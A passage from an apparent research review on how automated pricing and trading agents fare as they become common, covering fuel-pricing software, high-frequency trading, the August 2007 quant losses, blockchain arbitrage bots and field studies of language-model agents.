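Selection of the kind in the earlier example wouldn't easily produce this pattern, because margins would then also have risen somewhat in markets with one adopter. The stations' behaviour also fits the pattern. After both had adopted, a station was more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Undercutting then brings little extra business. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted, so a trial lasting a few months would have missed the increase. The delay suggests that the programs took time to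 learn that undercutting gains little.

Two stations without the software each earn about 8.4 cents a litre, and two with it each earn about 11.6. These are two of the four payoffs used to test a newcomer. If the other two, for a lone adopter and its rival, are also 8.4, any fee for the software makes adoption a loss until enough other stations adopt. At a fee of half a cent a litre, a station that can't tell whether its rival will adopt would break even when the share of adopters reached 0.5/3.2, or 16%. The models predict this positive frequency dependence for designs that reciprocate, such as Tit for Tat, which also gains only from meeting its own kind.

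The models are less good at explaining how the software first spread, when few adopters could have had a rival that used it. Brands may be the reason, since they can switch enough stations to it at once to pass the threshold.

The result depends on the assumption that a brand's decision affects margins only through the software, because adoption seems to have hardly any effect on margins in estimates that don't use the instrument. The assumption would be false if brands changed their pricing policy at the same time, and brands do change their policies, as Shell did in 2015 when it introduced price matching. Using local broadband as the instrument instead gave similar and somewhat larger effects for single stations, but the broadband data were too coarse to compare two-station markets.

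Some stations may also be misclassified, because one that only reacts to a rival's software can look like an adopter. Of nearly 1,300 two-station markets, 780 had no adopter, 390 had one, 69 had two that adopted at different times, and about 30 had two that adopted in the same month. So 34% of adopters had a rival that had also adopted, compared with 20% of non-adopters. This difference, the assortment, is 14 percentage points, but it falls to 6 without the same-month pairs. Some of the clustering may therefore come from mislabelled stations. Assad and colleagues repeated their analysis without the same-month pairs and got much the same results for margins.

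A revised version of the study used four measures of behaviour, including responses to oil prices and the weather. Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, report that it classified about 20% of stations as adopters and found that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% where all had adopted. The result therefore depends less on one way of identifying adopters, though the market and the method are largely the same.

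Neither version shows which program each station runs. Harrington (2024) writes that German stations widely adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems, but two adopters in the same town could still be using different products. The evidence therefore supports positive frequency dependence for pricing software as a class, but it doesn't show whether two copies of the same program raise margins more than two different programs do. Margins per litre also leave out the cost of the software and any lost sales, so they don't measure profit.

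### High-frequency trading

High-frequency traders run programs that buy and sell within fractions of a second. When a price moves on one exchange, the first program to reach another exchange can still trade at the old price, but slower ones arrive after the offer is gone. Baron, Brogaard and colleagues found in *Risk and return in high-frequency trading* that relative speed explains large differences in how well these firms perform. Firms that rose in the speed ranking after upgrading their connections inside the exchange's data centre performed better. Comparing each firm with itself before and after an upgrade rules out lasting differences between firms, such as a better strategy, but firms choose when to upgrade and may do so when they expect good months.

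If only relative speed matters, the number of equally fast rivals should matter too. Suppose the fastest firm can earn $100,000 a day and a top connection costs $20,000 a day. A firm that is alone at the top makes $80,000. If four firms tie and each wins a quarter of the races, each makes $5,000, and with six each loses about $3,300. In this example, a fast design has negative frequency dependence, like the design that always picks the fast server. But this is only arithmetic, and the evidence from upgrades concerns a firm's place in the ranking, not how many firms share that place.

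The crowding model also predicts that newcomers will keep arriving until the profit is gone, which doesn't seem to have happened. An earlier version of the study, *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, reports that revenues stayed highly concentrated over five years. New entrants typically were slower, earned less and were more likely to leave. In another early draft, Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko found that profits persisted and that the fastest firms earned the most.

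This is probably because rivals can't easily copy what makes these firms succeed. A newcomer could run the same program and still lose every race because its connection is slower. An analyst who defined the design as the program alone would count both firms as copies of one design and be unable to explain why one got rich and the other went bankrupt.

### The losses of August 2007

Copies can also hurt one another by leaving a market at the same time. In the week of 6 August 2007, hedge funds that chose stocks with quantitative models suffered unprecedented losses. These funds bought stocks their models rated highly and sold others short, borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less.

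Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007*, suggested that at least one large portfolio had to be closed quickly, probably because its owner needed cash. Selling the stocks it held lowered their prices, and buying back the stocks it had bet against raised theirs. Any fund with similar positions then lost on both sides. Funds that had borrowed to invest also came under pressure to sell, which moved prices further. A fund with $6 of positions for every $1 of its own money loses 30% of its capital when prices move 5% against it.

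The funds' actual positions were secret, so the researchers simulated what standard strategies would have held and earned. In a later study, Khandani and Lo (2011) used records of individual trades to find two bursts of selling, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August and from the opening of the market until 1 p.m. on 6 August. They also simulated a market-making strategy, which earns money by standing ready to buy and sell. The strategy lost heavily in the week of 6 August but was profitable before and after.

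That recovery is consistent with a temporary shortage of market makers, which Khandani and Lo say began on 8 August, and is evidence against the strategy having simply stopped working. But a simulated portfolio can't show who sold or why, and they call their own account conjecture.

If they are right, the frequency dependence was negative, because a forced sale does more damage when more funds hold the same stocks. The market-ecology simulation of Scholl and colleagues also predicts negative dependence, since each strategy's return falls as the strategy grows. But neither that simulation's average returns nor the replicator equation would have predicted a collapse in a particular week. The harm from similar positions may not appear until a fund has to sell, so a payoff table for trading agents should include runs in which one large copy must close all its positions at once.

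### Arbitrage bots on blockchains

Trading bots on a public blockchain leave a much better record, because anyone can look up their completed trades. On the Ethereum blockchain, programs called smart contracts hold money and exchange it automatically. If one exchange sells a token for 2 ether (Ethereum's currency) and another buys it for 3, a bot can make both trades in a single transaction and gain 1 ether. Only the first bot gets the money. Whoever assembles the next block of transactions decides their order, and bots can pay to go first.

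In *Flash Boys 2.0*, Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) recorded these contests as they happened. In one from November 2018, two bots made 85 bids in less than 14 seconds for trades worth 0.79 ether, about $267 at the time. A block included the winning bid after about five seconds. The winner paid only about $5, and the loser paid a little for its failed attempt. The bots kept bidding for another eight seconds, and by then the highest bid would have cost about 1 ether, more than the trades were worth.

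Across 138,948 such trades, the winning bot still kept a median of 65% of the revenue after bidding, and most opportunities had only one taker. Even when bots competed, winners usually kept the larger part, so the researchers suspected that bots were holding back their bids without any agreement.

One research team's trading bot gives an early hint of crowding. In August 2017, the team published a description of the opportunity the bot exploited and estimated that such a bot could make $2,500 a day. Other bots soon outcompeted the team's, and most of the profitable bots in its later data had started shortly after the publication. The market was also changing in other ways, so this isn't a clean test of crowding.

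More recent data show larger payments for priority. Sarenche and Liu (2026), in *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets*, analysed arbitrage within Ethereum in 2023. Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*, studied 19 firms that trade between Ethereum and conventional crypto exchanges, from August 2023 to March 2025. The shares in this table follow from their totals:

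| Trades | Revenue | Share the bots kept |
|---|---|---|
| Within Ethereum, all bots | $37.8 million | 23% |
| Within Ethereum, high-volume bots | $28.8 million | 23% |
| Within Ethereum, high-margin bots | $1.6 million | 76% |
| Between exchanges, all 19 firms | $233.8 million | 39% |
| Between exchanges, without the two largest firms | $91.3 million | 57% |

Most of the rest went to block builders, the specialists who now assemble Ethereum's blocks. The last row leaves out the firms Wintermute and SCP because each is integrated with a builder, so some of the money it pays stays within one business. Counting those payments as profit lost to competition would overstate its effect.

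The high-margin bots seek out scarce opportunities that fewer rivals may notice, but their profits don't prove that rare designs do better. Sarenche and Liu defined the group by its average profit per trade, so it was bound to look profitable. Their data also omit failed bids, so they don't show how many rivals each bot faced, and actual profits were probably lower. Wu and colleagues had to estimate revenue because half of each trade takes place off the blockchain. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 65% from 2019, which is a median per trade.

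A better test comes from Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum that sells speed directly. Since April 2025 it has auctioned a 200-millisecond head start for each minute of trading. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If the head start is worth $20 to one firm and $18 to another, the first firm pays $18 and keeps $2. If the second firm doesn't bid, the first pays only the minimum price. A bidder's profit therefore depends on whether a similar rival also bids.

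*The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Ferreira Torres, 2025) covers nearly 495,000 of these auctions, up to April 2026. Three companies won 99.74% of them. Wintermute paid 1,079 ether for its head starts, or 48% of the arbitrage profits it made with them, and Selini Capital paid 1,009 ether, or 38%. *TimeBoost* (2025) reports that bids predict profits fairly well over longer periods but poorly for a single minute.

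*Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution* (2026) reports that Wintermute and Selini stopped bidding against each other on 12 February 2026 and began to buy access through the third company, Kairos. Kairos had won 1.4% of auctions before that date and won 99.6% over the next six days. Messias and Ferreira Torres found that the average price of a head start fell from between $10 and $30 to $5.65. Arbitrum raised its minimum price on 18 February, so prices after that date reflect both changes. The firms also chose to stop bidding, presumably because they expected to gain. Still, this is much better evidence than a comparison of different bots, because the market and the main traders were the same before and after.

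Anyone can also re-run a blockchain transaction without the competing transactions that came before it. In one block, Kairos submitted six transactions from different accounts, all calling the same contract. The first two succeeded and the other four failed. When Messias and Ferreira Torres replayed each one separately at the start of the block, all six succeeded, so the four had failed only because similar transactions came first. About 30% of all transactions sent with the head start failed, though not necessarily for this reason.

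In these markets, a design does worse as it becomes more common, which is what the crowding model predicts. The model with an access fee also describes where the money goes, since Arbitrum is in the same position as the server's owner in that model. But it assumes that the agents keep competing, so it wouldn't have predicted that the two main rivals would share an intermediary, or that the number of large firms trading between Ethereum and other exchanges would fall from 23 to 11, as Wu and colleagues report.

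### Language-model agents in the field

So far, field data on deployed language-model agents provide more evidence about which model does better than about how many copies of it a market can support. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) describes a large experiment with sales assistants on 100 websites. From May to September 2026, the researchers randomly assigned each visitor to one of several agents, including Javo (a model trained on sales conversations) and an agent running a frontier model. All the agents had the same chat window, tools, instructions and time limit, so any difference in sales should come from the model.

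Randomly assigning visitors prevents selection bias, but it doesn't vary how many competing shops use Javo. A better assistant might persuade people to buy something they would otherwise have gone without, in which case its advantage could survive widespread use. It might instead win customers from a competing shop, and the advantage would shrink once that shop had it too. The experiment measures the advantage in only one mix of shops with and without Javo, so it can't show whether the advantage grows or shrinks as more shops use it. Researchers could test this by grouping shops that compete for the same customers, then giving Javo to a few shops in some groups and to nearly all of them in others.

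Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, are a natural place to look for crowding, because every bet moves the price against the next trader with the same opinion. *Prediction Arena* (2026) had ten language models trade on such markets, some with real money and some with simulated money. In three days of simulated trading, GPT-5.4 gained 1.2% on five trades and GLM-5 lost 4.1% on twelve. According to the paper, luck alone could explain a difference of 5% over so short a time. Simulated trades also leave the real price unchanged, so a thousand copies could make the same bet without worsening the price for each other. Live trading can reveal crowding only if the number of copies varies, and this contest compared different models rather than different numbers of copies.

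*Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) comes closer to studying how a design spreads. It reconstructs the trades of individual accounts on Polymarket, a large prediction market, and groups the accounts by six features of their behaviour. It then tests, with simulated and live trades, whether someone who copies a successful account can get similar results despite buying after the original trader has already moved the price. But an account's trading record doesn't identify the program behind it, and a person, a simple script and a language model could all fall into the same group.

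Willis and colleagues cite crawlers that knocked small code-hosting sites offline while gathering training data, a case of a shared resource failing under heavy use. An outage shows that the total load was too high, but not what any one crawler gained or lost. The shared-resource models predict the damage to the site, but to work out which crawler design would spread, an analyst would also need to know how many crawlers of each design were running, how much useful data each collected, and whether its operator lost anything when the site went down.
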